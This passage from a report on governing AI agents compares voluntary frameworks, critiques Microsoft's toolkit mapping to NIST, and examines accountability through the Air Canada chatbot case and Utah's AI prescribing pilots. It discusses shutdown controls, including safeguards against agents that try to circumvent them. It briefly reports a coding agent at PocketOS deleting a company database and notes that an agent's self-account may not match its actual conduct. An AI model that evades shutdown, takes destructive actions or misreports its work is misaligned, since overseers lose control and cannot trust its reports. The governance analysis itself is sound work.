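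IMDA also wants organisations to audit the people who approve an agent's actions. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and very fast responses may indicate fatigue. Neither figure is conclusive on its own, since a good agent would also produce a low override rate. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers write down their reasons before they approve or reject.

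Version 1.5 puts more weight on what happens after launch. IMDA recommends that organisations define which events trigger a new review, including a new model, a modified tool, a change in the business, worse performance or a new legal requirement. Rewording a prompt might need only a light check, whereas giving the agent more autonomy might need a full governance review. Version 1.5 also covers the loss of skills in more detail. If agents take over the simple work that new employees learn from, a company may have nobody who can do the job by hand when the agent fails. IMDA therefore recommends that organisations identify the core skills of each job and keep people practising them.

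The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, has 75,000 employees and sorts its agents into five levels of agency, which determine how they are reviewed. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to the company's technical architects and, where appropriate, to testing. The case study gives no figures on whether this procedure has prevented any problems.

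The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley published its 67-page *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* in February 2026. A profile adapts a general framework to a particular use. NIST published one for generative AI in 2024, with twelve areas of risk and more than 200 suggested actions, Dhiman notes. As a university centre, Berkeley's cannot impose its profile's recommendations, although PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) often describes them as mandates.

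The profile grades autonomy on six levels, from L0, where a person controls the system directly, to L5, where the user only observes. Agents at L4 and L5 need stronger oversight, including emergency shutdown and full activity logs. Deployers should also write policies specific to agents, covering which decisions they delegate, which tools an agent may use and whether it may set its own sub-goals. Companies that buy agents should put safeguards into the contract and get suppliers to disclose how autonomous their products are.

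PPC Land also describes an escalation path in which software monitors routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee takes the most critical cases. Both failures and near misses trigger a notification, and organisations report incidents to oversight bodies and add them to public databases. After a shutdown, staff look for the root cause and identify what needs fixing before they restart the agent. The profile also notes that logs detailed enough to hold someone accountable can amount to continuous surveillance. It recommends logging only what safety, security and accountability require, and limiting how long the organisation keeps the logs.

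The third document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May with five partner agencies (CISA, 2026). Most of it is about security engineering. Under the heading of governance, it recommends that organisations maintain policies for managing agents, define legal accountability and risk ownership in those policies, and build their AI literacy.

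The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. They advise organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, rehearse their response to a compromised agent, and widen an agent's access in phases. Organisations should also consider whether they need an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it. The agencies recommend managing agents within existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

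### The five frameworks compared

In the table, "silent" means the document itself does not cover the subject. The ISO column is based on Dhiman's account, and the Berkeley column is based on PPC Land's.

| | NIST framework 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Singapore, version 1.5 | Berkeley profile | Six-agency guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary, certifiable | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
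| Accountability | Executives take responsibility for risk decisions; the organisation documents roles | Policies and responsibilities form part of an audited management system | Leaders, product teams, security teams and users each have duties | Developers, vendors, buyers and users each have duties; a senior committee takes critical cases | Policies define legal accountability and risk ownership |
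| Culture | Critical thinking, a safety-first mindset and shared information about incidents | Treats culture as something that shapes AI outcomes | Training, prompt reporting of faults, upkeep of core skills | Users review approval requests and help refine oversight policies | AI literacy; silent on raising concerns |
| Law | The organisation understands, manages and documents its legal requirements | Leaves law, contract or context to define unacceptable risk | New legal requirements trigger a review; people approve actions that may create liability | Incident reports go to oversight bodies; regulation helps set how long logs are kept | Legal accountability only |
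| Outside engagement | Feedback from outside the team, with affected communities consulted as risk tolerance requires | Impact assessment covers individuals, groups and society | Feedback from users; the value chain ends with them | Input from users and other relevant actors | Security partners and outside reviewers; silent on affected people |
| Appeals | Users and impacted communities can appeal; monitoring plans include appeal and override | Impact assessment covers people who might later want to appeal | A human contact for dissatisfied users, but not for other affected people | Counts difficulty in contesting an agent's behaviour as a risk | Silent |

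None of the five is binding, unlike the EU's AI Act and, for US federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21. A law can still give legal weight to a voluntary document. Dhiman reports that Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. The state repealed and replaced that act in 2026.

Accountability is the best-covered subject, and the guidance for agents is often more specific about it than NIST is. The guidance covers outsiders less well. The six agencies wrote for people who defend networks, so the outsiders in their guidance are mainly attackers, suppliers and allies. IMDA provides for people who are unhappy with a decision only if they are users. A customer who complains to a company's service agent would get a human contact, but a supplier whose quote the procurement agent rejected would not, because the supplier may never have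 dealt with the agent. A deployer that replaced the NIST framework with these two newer documents would get much better advice on permissions and reviewers, but the supplier would lose its right to appeal.

### Whether the older frameworks fit agents

Several of these sources argue that frameworks from before 2026 do not suit agents. PPC Land reports that, according to the Berkeley profile, many of these frameworks centre on the model and may not account well for an agent's tools, surroundings or dealings with other agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners add that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents. Dhiman sees a widening gap between agentic AI and all three instruments he compares. IMDA is less critical, saying that the existing principles still apply but that organisations have to translate them into practice for agents.

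The company would have these same duties if it ranked its suppliers with a fixed scoring formula instead of an agent. It would still need to know which laws applied to the ranking, an executive would still have to accept the risk, and employees would still need to feel able to report scores that looked wrong. Small suppliers would still know things about the quote form that the company did not, and a supplier who lost a contract to a faulty score would have the same reason to appeal. NIST's wording on all these duties refers to an "AI system" and does not depend on how the system works, so it applies to agents unchanged.

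The procedures that fulfil the duties need to change for agents, as the inventory of AI systems in Govern 1.6 shows. A scoring formula stays where it is deployed, but employees can easily create new agents, and some agents can start sub-agents, so an annual list soon goes out of date. IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and issuing all identities from one central system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend periodically comparing that register with the agents actually running. Wiley Connect's *Managing Agentic AI in Real‑World Use* mentions two related efforts outside NIST's framework, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and its project on agent identity and authorisation.

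Agents also change what human oversight has to cover. Under Govern 3.2, an organisation should define roles for people who work with and oversee AI. With the formula, one buyer could read each ranking before placing an order. An agent may take too many steps for anyone to review them all closely, so the deployer has to decide which steps need approval, how much autonomy each kind of task allows, and how to tell whether its reviewers are still paying attention. These decisions fit within the NIST framework, but it gives little advice on making them, and this is where the 2026 documents add the most.

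Periodic review, under Govern 1.5, has a similar gap. A yearly review may be enough for a formula that changes once a year, but a supplier can update the model behind an agent at any time, and a small change to one agent can affect others that rely on its output. IMDA's triggers address this by starting a review when something changes. Measure 2.4 already calls for monitoring systems in use, so a company that has adopted that outcome can attach the triggers to it.

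Manage 2.4 covers stopping a system that behaves in ways its deployer did not intend. Switching off the formula would do little more than halt the rankings, but switching off an agent halfway through a task may leave a purchase order open, an email unanswered and a second agent waiting for data. PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile therefore provides for both partial and complete shutdown, and for safeguards against an agent that tries to circumvent either. The company also needs someone who can finish the purchase by hand, which is one practical reason for IMDA's concern about lost skills.

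The duty to hear appeals is old, but AI agents make the evidence harder to obtain. With the formula, a reviewer could rerun the supplier's score and find the mistake. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a payment task split among several agents. When the outcome is wrong, scattered logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to say which agent or design choice caused it. Running the agents again may not help, because the same prompt can produce different actions. The agencies recommend a unified log of what agents pass to one another, mainly so that organisations can investigate errors and attacks. A reviewer hearing a supplier's appeal would need the same log, so the deployer would have to decide in advance to keep it long enough and let the reviewer read it.

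## Testing one runtime toolkit against the NIST framework

Microsoft has compared its own runtime controls with the whole NIST framework. Its Agent Governance Toolkit is free, open-source software that intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks them against a company's rules before they take effect. In its April 2026 launch post, Microsoft (2026) also listed a kill switch, approval workflows that can require several approvers, and signatures that show whether anyone has tampered with a plug-in. A company could use the toolkit to enforce the procurement agent's vendor list and its 5,000-euro limit. A review by the consultancy Rubinlake, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, describes the releases as public previews whose changes may break existing installations.

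### Twelve out of nineteen

Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) is a self-assessment of how well the toolkit covers the framework. Version 1.0, dated 14 July 2026, appears to be the latest. Microsoft rates 12 of 19 items "fully addressed", 7 "partially addressed" and none as gaps. It calls these items subcategories, but they are NIST's 19 categories, which contain 72 subcategories.

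Scoring whole categories hides differences between their subcategories. Measure 2 has 13 subcategories, on subjects as different as privacy, security and environmental impact, but counts as much toward the total as Map 4, which has two. The total also doesn't match Microsoft's own rows, which add up to 13 categories fully addressed and 6 partially addressed. Measure 3 may explain the difference. Microsoft rates it as fully addressed, but says the toolkit loses its record of an agent's normal behaviour when a session ends, and lists this as a gap to fix.

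An item counts as fully addressed if production-ready code, with tests and documentation, meets its requirements. It counts as a gap only if no code or documentation addresses it, so even minimal coverage avoids that rating. Govern 3, on the workforce, gets a "partial" for the toolkit's contribution guide, code of conduct, community guide and security policy, but these documents are for people who work on the toolkit, not the workforce of a company that installs it.

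### Labels and evidence

Three of the six Govern categories have labels that do not match NIST's text. Microsoft rates all three as fully addressed.

| Category | Subject in NIST's text | Microsoft's label | Microsoft's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 4 | A culture that considers and communicates AI risk | Practices with third parties | Signed plug-ins, security scans of outside tools, limits on where agents can send data |
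| Govern 5 | Engagement with relevant people, including those outside the team | Risk management processes | A classifier for the EU AI Act's risk levels, a detector for agents that behave abnormally |
| Govern 6 | Third-party software and data, and other supply chain issues | Alignment with applicable requirements | Documents that map the toolkit to seven other frameworks |

The labels may be simple mistakes, and much of the evidence is useful under other headings. For example, signed plug-ins and security scans are relevant to Govern 6, and the mapping documents could help a lawyer with Govern 1.1. But none of the evidence concerns culture or outside engagement, and the assessment gives both categories full marks without examining them.

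Even correctly labelled evidence can be much narrower than its category. For Govern 2, on accountability, Microsoft cites a tamper-evident log. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The toolkit also divides blame among agents using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds to a result over every order in which they could join. Suppose one agent supplies an outdated price and a second fails to check it, and the company overpays by 600 euros. If neither mistake alone would have caused a loss, whichever agent is added second accounts for the full 600 euros, and averaging over the two orders assigns 300 euros to each.

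That calculation may help an engineer decide which agent to repair first, but it does not identify who let the two agents spend money together or whether that person had the authority to do so. Under Govern 2.3, executives should take responsibility for decisions about risk. The *Govern* section of NIST's Playbook suggests that they declare how much risk they will tolerate and give staff the power and resources to manage it. A company can have an intact log even if no executive has done either.

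Microsoft's main evidence for Measure 3 is drift detection, a form of anomaly detection. This is a reasonable way to track some risks under Measure 3.1, but Microsoft's evidence includes no route for appeals, which Measure 3.3 calls for. If the procurement agent has always misread quotes from small suppliers, the detector will treat another misreading as normal behaviour and won't flag it.

Microsoft's documents overlook appeals elsewhere too. Under Govern 1.5, NIST's Playbook suggests giving affected people ways to contest outcomes and to opt out. Microsoft finds no gaps in Govern 1, citing more than ten policy engines and related tools. Its *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) Template*, a form that comes with the toolkit, matches the right to an effective remedy with approval workflows. In those workflows, staff approve an action before it happens, which doesn't give a remedy to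 a supplier that has already lost the order.

Map 3.2 covers the costs of an AI system's errors, including non-financial costs. Microsoft's assessment also replaces these with the toolkit's own costs, reporting that a full check slows an agent down by about a tenth of a millisecond. It rates Map 3 as only partially addressed, but the gap it identifies is the lack of a business case for the toolkit. These substitutions are examples of what Koch calls conflating governance objectives with technical mechanisms.

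### The 19 Govern subcategories

Going through Govern one subcategory at a time shows more clearly what software can contribute. The classification below is this report's own, not NIST's or Microsoft's. It covers software in general, so it credits software with some things the toolkit does not do.

"Can do" means software can carry out the main task once people have chosen the settings. "Records" means people have to do the main task, but software can supply information for it or keep useful proof that they did it. "Cannot" means the outcome depends so much on people's attitudes, authority or judgement that a record would show little more than that a formality was completed.

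| Subcategory | Outcome | Software | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | The organisation understands, manages and documents its legal requirements | Records | Software can store duties, dates and proof, but someone has to interpret the law |
| 1.2 | Policies include the characteristics of trustworthy AI | Records | Software can link each rule to its aim, but people decide what "fair" means and what to give up for it |
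| 1.3 | Risk tolerance determines the level of risk management | Records | Software can multiply impact by likelihood, but people set the tolerance and judge the impact |
| 1.4 | Transparent policies and controls set out the risk process | Records | Software can publish policies and track changes, but people choose the priorities |
| 1.5 | The organisation plans monitoring and periodic review | Records | Software can supply figures and reminders, but people judge whether the process works |
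| 1.6 | The organisation keeps an inventory of its AI systems | Can do | Software can register each agent and block any that is not on the list |
| 1.7 | The organisation retires AI systems safely | Can do | Software can stop an agent, withdraw its credentials and archive its files |
| 2.1 | Roles and lines of communication are documented and clear | Records | Software can show who does what, but managers assign the work and make sure people understand it |
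| 2.2 | Staff and partners receive training | Records | Software can deliver a course and log who finished it, but someone has to judge whether they can do the job |
| 2.3 | Executives take responsibility for decisions about risk | Cannot | Software can store a signature, but it cannot answer for the decision |
| 3.1 | A diverse team informs decisions | Cannot | An attendance list shows who was in the room, not whether anyone listened to them |
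| 3.2 | Policies define roles in human oversight | Records | Software can send requests to the right reviewer, but people decide which steps need review |
| 4.1 | Policies and practices foster critical thinking and a safety-first mindset | Cannot | Staff have to be willing to object, and managers have to be willing to change course |
| 4.2 | Teams document and communicate risks and impacts | Records | Software can provide logs and templates, but people work out who might be harmed |
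| 4.3 | Practices enable testing, incident identification and information sharing | Records | Software can run tests and flag anomalies, but people decide what to test for and whom to tell |
| 5.1 | The organisation collects, considers and uses outside feedback | Cannot | Software can collect replies, but it cannot weigh one group's interests against another's |
| 5.2 | Teams build adjudicated feedback into the system | Records | Software can link a ruling to a design change, but people make the ruling |
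| 6.1 | Policies address third-party risks, including intellectual property | Records | Software can reject an unsigned plug-in, but people negotiate contracts and assess rights |
| 6.2 | The organisation has contingency plans for third-party failures | Can do | Software can cut off a failed service and switch to a backup that people have chosen |

Software can do 3 of the 19 subcategories, support 12 with records, and cannot do 4. Some of these ratings are debatable. Retiring an agent also involves finding someone to take over its work, so a stricter reader might move 1.7 and 6.2 to "records", leaving only the inventory under "can do". A more generous reader might move 4.3 from "records" to "can do", since software can do a lot of testing by itself. Of the four that software cannot do, 5.1 is the closest call, because collecting feedback is part of the outcome. But NIST's Playbook warns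 that consultation can turn into "participation washing", and stored survey replies would look much the same whether or not anyone had acted on them.

The four tasks that software cannot do fall under Govern 2, 3, 4 and 5. Microsoft rates Govern 2, 4 and 5 as fully addressed. It rates Govern 3 lower and says the missing pieces are "primarily an organizational obligation". That description applies equally to executive responsibility, culture and outside engagement.

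### What a deployer can conclude from the mapping

Microsoft's disclaimer at the top of the assessment states that it is neither a certification nor a third-party audit, and that organisations must do their own assessments with qualified auditors. Microsoft's *Compliance*, the index of all the toolkit's mappings, asks readers to report any control that does not work as claimed. The rights template, which senior management has to sign, also addresses much of what the NIST mapping leaves out. Its questions cover whether affected people can contest decisions, whether there is a complaint procedure, and whether the deployer has consulted workers' representatives and affected communities.

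A deployer can properly conclude only that the toolkit contains code for certain tasks. For instance, a company worried about tampered plug-ins can see that Microsoft has built a signature check and where to find it. Its engineers can then test that check on the version they plan to install. The mapping is useful for this because it names the file behind most of its claims.

The mapping does not show that any control is working at a particular company. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that if a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules, it allows every action, even though its dashboard may show the agent as "governed". Two companies could therefore cite the same mapping when only one is blocking anything. Strict mode, which has to be turned on, avoids this by denying any action the rules do not expressly permit.

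Microsoft's limitations page also describes two problems that a deployer who read only the scorecard would miss. The toolkit does not recognise when several permitted actions add up to a harmful one, such as reading a customer list and then posting it in a public channel. The toolkit also records what an agent attempted and whether the action was allowed, but does not verify the result. Even so, the assessment lists no gaps under Manage 4, which covers monitoring.

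Some mappings rest on even less evidence. Microsoft's *NIST RFI* (2026) compares the toolkit with questions about agent security that the US government put to the public. An automated scan searched the toolkit's files for keywords such as "identity" and "audit", then rated 8 items "yes", 15 "partial" and 2 as gaps. Microsoft notes that the scan did not test how the software behaves when it runs. A deployer should therefore find out how a mapping was made before relying on its totals.

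NIST does not weight its categories, so the scorecard's figure of 63% fully addressed doesn't measure compliance or how much of the risk is managed. A deployer also can't infer from it that little work remains. For the procurement agent, the toolkit lacks any test of whether the ranking is fair, which Microsoft itself lists as a high-priority gap.

A deployer can make the mapping more useful by redoing it by subcategory. NIST hosts a comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 at this level of detail, which makes it hard to put the supply chain and company culture in the same row. The *ISO 42001 mapping* from FSI-AgentGov, an individual's project, adds a separate "Org" mark for duties the organisation must carry out itself, such as writing its policy and holding management reviews. With that mark, a blank in the software column no longer looks like a fault in the software, so there is no need to fill it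 with a code of conduct.

Each row also needs a named person and the evidence that person will produce. For Govern 2.3, this might be the finance director and a signed decision on how much the agent may spend. For Measure 3.3, it might be a reviewer outside the purchasing team and a file of suppliers' appeals with their outcomes. Even rows that software can handle need an owner. Rubinlake points out that changing one of the toolkit's rules means editing a file, running tests and deploying the result, which leaves legal and compliance staff dependent on engineers.

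Newer products may make the technical rows easier to check. In *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (November 2026), Microsoft announced a compliance feature for Foundry, its commercial AI platform. The feature is meant to confirm that every control is in place across all of a company's agents. If it works, it could reveal an agent running without its purchase limit. The company would still have to find out whether the finance director had agreed to the limit, and whether a rejected supplier could get anyone to reconsider.

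## Who answers for an agent

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, described accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the procurement agent overpays, the actor might be the purchasing director and the forum the company's board. The director could lose the agent, the budget or their job if the board finds the explanation inadequate.

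The agent can't take the director's place. It can generate an account of its actions, as the coding agent at PocketOS did after deleting the company's database, but that account may not match what produced them. The agent also has no job or money to lose.

### Cause, liability and traceability

Suppose the agent misreads a scanned quote of 14 euros a lamp as 41 euros and gives the order to a rival that charges more than 14. The misreading caused the loss, and the engineer who connected the document reader and the supplier who sent a blurred scan contributed less directly. The purchasing director, who may have had no direct involvement, still has to answer for the loss because they approved the agent for scanned quotes without asking how often it misread them.

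Legal liability is the narrower question of whether a court or regulator can order somebody to pay, stop or put something right. Liability often falls on the company, which may share it with suppliers by contract. The company can pay damages without anyone inside it explaining the decision that led to them. A director may also have to explain a ranking to the board even if it broke no law.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records which agent did what. Software does this well, and developers sometimes present it as accountability. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes a governance platform that can copy each agent's registration to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter unnoticed. The entry holds the agent's identifier, its risk tier, and digital fingerprints of its credentials and compliance record. The paper argues that writing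 policy changes and serious incidents to this ledger meets the accountability and record-keeping duties set out by NIST.

The ledger would work well for record-keeping, but the registration fields describe the agent, not the person who judged it safe enough to run. The platform also puts changes in an agent's risk or permissions to a "decentralised autonomous organisation", a body whose members usually vote through software. A vote can decide whether a change goes ahead without making any particular person responsible for explaining it.

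### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt booked two flights, applied within days and got no refund.

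In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Air Canada never explained why, but tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the argument to mean "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called this remarkable and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

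Rivers decided the case under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and carelessly made, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was on another page of its website. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

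The ruling is a limited guide to agents because the chatbot gave information but took no action, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. Liability also rested on a lack of reasonable care, so the ruling does not settle whether a company is liable when it takes reasonable care and its agent still makes a mistake.

In February 2023, before the case, an Air Canada employee admitted to Moffatt in correspondence that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. Moffatt had an explanation, but the airline faced no real consequence until the tribunal imposed one a year later. The ruling didn't settle who at Air Canada should have compared the chatbot's answers with the fare rules, which was for the airline to decide.

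### Six decisions to assign

A deployer makes at least six decisions over an agent's life, and different people can be responsible for them. For the procurement agent, a workable division might be as follows.

| Decision | What it settles | Who could hold it | Evidence that they made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the use | Whether an agent should do this work at all | Purchasing director, with legal and security advice | A signed approval that names permitted and excluded uses |
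| Setting its authority | Which tools it has, what it may spend and when it must ask | Finance director for the limit, system owner for the settings | The limit, the reason for it and the matching configuration |
| Accepting remaining risk | Which possible harms the company will live with after applying its controls | An executive with the power to refuse | A dated statement of those harms, with an expiry date |
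| Changing its scope | Whether it gets a new tool, a new model or a new kind of purchase | Whoever approved the original use | A fresh approval for each material change |
| Stopping it | When to halt it and who may do so | Any operator on duty | A log of halts and rehearsals |
| Retiring it | When to end its use, and who takes over its work and records | Purchasing director | Withdrawn credentials, archived logs and a named successor |

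Accepting risk is the easiest of these to fake. If a project manager with a launch deadline signs the statement, the signature is evidence only that they wanted to launch. The signatory needs enough authority to refuse, and enough information about suppliers to know what risks the company is accepting on the suppliers' behalf.

People often change an agent's scope without noticing that they are making a decision. For example, an engineer raises the limit from 5,000 to 8,000 euros during a busy week, or connects the agent to a second catalogue, and the approval on file no longer matches what the agent can do. IMDA's list of events that trigger a new review helps if a particular person is responsible for acting on each trigger.

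Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. An operator who sees strange orders at two in the morning should be able to halt the agent without finding a director first, and shouldn't be penalised for a false alarm. Restarting can wait for the director, since once the agent has stopped, the company has time to find out what went wrong.

### The inventory and the named owner

None of this works for an agent that nobody knows about, so the inventory that Govern 1.6 calls for has to include every agent the organisation runs. Listing each agent by name helps the security team find it. To support accountability, each entry also has to give the agent's purpose, its authority, the six decision-holders, the date of the last approval and the conditions for retirement.

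Each entry should have one named owner. Koch's method already gives every control an owner, but the person who manages the vendor list may know nothing about the spending limit. The agent's owner answers for how the controls work together. IMDA would let a company tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Any of these is enough to trace a login, but the last two don't establish who is accountable, because people in a department can keep passing a question to one another and a supervising agent needs an owner too.

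Companies often have to choose between an agent owner in the business and one in IT. An IT employee can change the agent's settings, but a business owner, such as a purchasing director, decides whether the work is worth its risks and can arrange for people to do it by hand. The owner is better placed in the business, with a system owner in IT who has a recognised duty to report problems. Owners also leave, so an inventory of agents needs a rule for replacing them. A strict rule would suspend the agent if no successor accepts ownership within a set time.

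### The board and the three lines of defence

A board of directors sets the risk tolerance, decides which uses of agents need its own consent, and holds executives to those limits, but it does not need to approve each agent. To do this, it needs to see exceptions, such as agents running without owners or risk acceptances that have expired, and it would learn very little from a count of deployed agents.

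Below the board, many large companies divide responsibility among three lines of defence. Operating teams are the first line and own the risks their work creates. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and they set standards, advise the operating teams and challenge them. Internal audit, the third line, checks the work of the other two and reports to the board, so that the managers it examines don't control what the board hears. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, dropped "of defence" from the name in 2020 because good risk management also helps an organisation reach its aims.

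For the procurement agent, the purchasing team would watch the orders and correct the ranking. Risk staff might require a quarterly test of whether small suppliers lose more often than their prices warrant, and could demand changes if the team explained the results away. An auditor would check that the test happened, that it used real orders and that somebody acted on the result.

The arrangement can fail when each line assumes another has checked the agent. For example, purchasing may assume that compliance has cleared the agent, when compliance has reviewed only the paperwork and audit has only sampled those reviews. The arrangement is also expensive. A firm of 30 people may have one manager doing the work of the first two lines. An outside accountant or a director with no stake in the agent could then provide the independent check.

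### The moral crumple zone

Air Canada's argument would have left no person or company answering for the chatbot. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes the opposite failure, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

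One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly in manual control with unreliable readings, put the aircraft into a stall from which it never recovered. They made serious errors, but years of automation had given them less practice at flying by hand, and the system returned control to them when it was hardest to use.

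An approval gate can put an employee in the same position. Suppose a junior buyer has to clear 200 orders an hour and sees only the vendor's name and the total. When a bad order goes through, the log entry contains the buyer's name and the time of approval, but not the names of the manager who set the quota or the engineer who left the competing quotes off the screen.

Whether the buyer deserves blame depends on whether they had the facts, the time to consider them, and the authority to refuse without being punished. A buyer who had all three and approved an obviously false invoice should answer for it. Elish's idea is a reason to examine how much control people really had, but it doesn't excuse everyone who works with automation.

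Customers can end up in the crumple zone too. When Air Canada replied that the correct fare rule was on another page, it was in effect expecting a grieving passenger to check the chatbot's answers.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah gives companies temporary relief from some state rules so it can study new uses of AI. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system is open only to adults and must choose from preapproved topical treatments.

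The physicians' role shrinks in stages. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For roughly the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. In the last stage, physicians check only a sample of prescriptions.

Published accounts disagree on how physicians review the prescriptions at each stage. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's post, describes two physicians working independently in the first stage, reviews at least weekly in the second, and in the third a monthly sample of 10% plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. Under the company's version, about 90% of last-stage prescriptions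 with no escalation or side effect would reach patients without a physician ever reading them.

Nolla can't widen the system's authority alone. ABC News reports that moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The need for outside approval is a strength of the design, but the targets are less demanding than they look. If a serious event happens to each patient independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none among 100 patients is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is still 5% when $p$ is about 3%. A first stage with no serious events therefore can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%, and physicians have already caught some of the system's mistakes in that stage. Nolla also says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, so the system could do slightly worse in the pilot and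 still meet the 95% target.

The definition of agreement matters as much as the target. An earlier Utah pilot uses a system from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctronic would miss a 95% target on the first measure but meet it on the second. The sample was small and the physicians supplied the data.

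The reviewers' independence is also questionable. Zaid Fadul is Nolla's chief medical advisor and also belongs to the physician team that oversees the pilot, which the three lines are meant to prevent. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla will send the state's AI office monthly reports on patients served and outcomes observed. The state's view of the pilot therefore depends largely on what the company notices and passes on.

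Doctronic's pilot comes closer to a moral crumple zone. Physicians reviewed the first 250 requests before any prescription reached a pharmacy. In later phases the system decides independently, but a Doctronic physician will still appear as the prescriber, according to Drug Topics (2026). A prescription could then carry the name of a physician who never saw it. The company has, however, acknowledged that it is liable along with its physicians. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system, and preserves the right of anyone it harms to seek legal remedies. These terms make it harder for the company to let a physician take the blame alone, but they don't give the physician any more control over the system.

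Under the draft agreement, either the state's AI office or Doctronic may end the arrangement at any time and for any reason, but the state's Medical Licensing Board has no such power. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the board challenged the pilot, arguing that it was best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care, and that the AI office declined to suspend the pilot. The office found the system safe and noted that physicians were overseeing the current phase, which is less reassuring about later phases, when physicians will do less. In its reply to the board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) added that the system must pass complex cases to a physician and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician's review.

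Members of the licensing board helped design the later pilot, which gave them influence at the start but not, by itself, the authority to stop the system once it is running. The state's authority is also limited. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal clearance.

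### Release reviews and halts at OpenAI

OpenAI has assigned two of the same decisions, approval and stopping, for its own models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The first review matters because employees may connect a model to the company's code and internal systems long before customers can use it.

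A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, not counting the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. The agent at PocketOS took nine seconds to delete the database, so such a halt would have come too late even if someone had been watching. It is better suited to harm that builds up over minutes or hours.

Often only the team running a job knows how to stop it, and central control removes that obstacle. It works best if the person with the power to halt the job doesn't first have to persuade that team, whose work will suffer. Under Utah's arrangement, Nolla needs an outside body's consent to advance, whereas OpenAI wrote the requirements for its own reviews.

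### A stress test of roles and authority

A deployer can name every responsible person and still find that those people can't get anything changed. In July 2026, Simons and Broniatowski's *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* examined this problem by simulating the use of the NIST framework at a consumer lender. The language model GPT-5.5 played an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager and a system owner.

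Each role dealt with two systems, a conventional model that scores loan risk and a language-model copilot that helps staff assess applications. Each also faced three problems: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who had gradually come to rely too much on the system. Five runs of each of the 24 combinations of role, system and problem produced 120 responses, which a language model scored.

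The central score measures whether work under the framework can travel through the organisation. It is the lowest of four component scores, each from 0 to 2:

$$T = \min(R, M, V, A)$$

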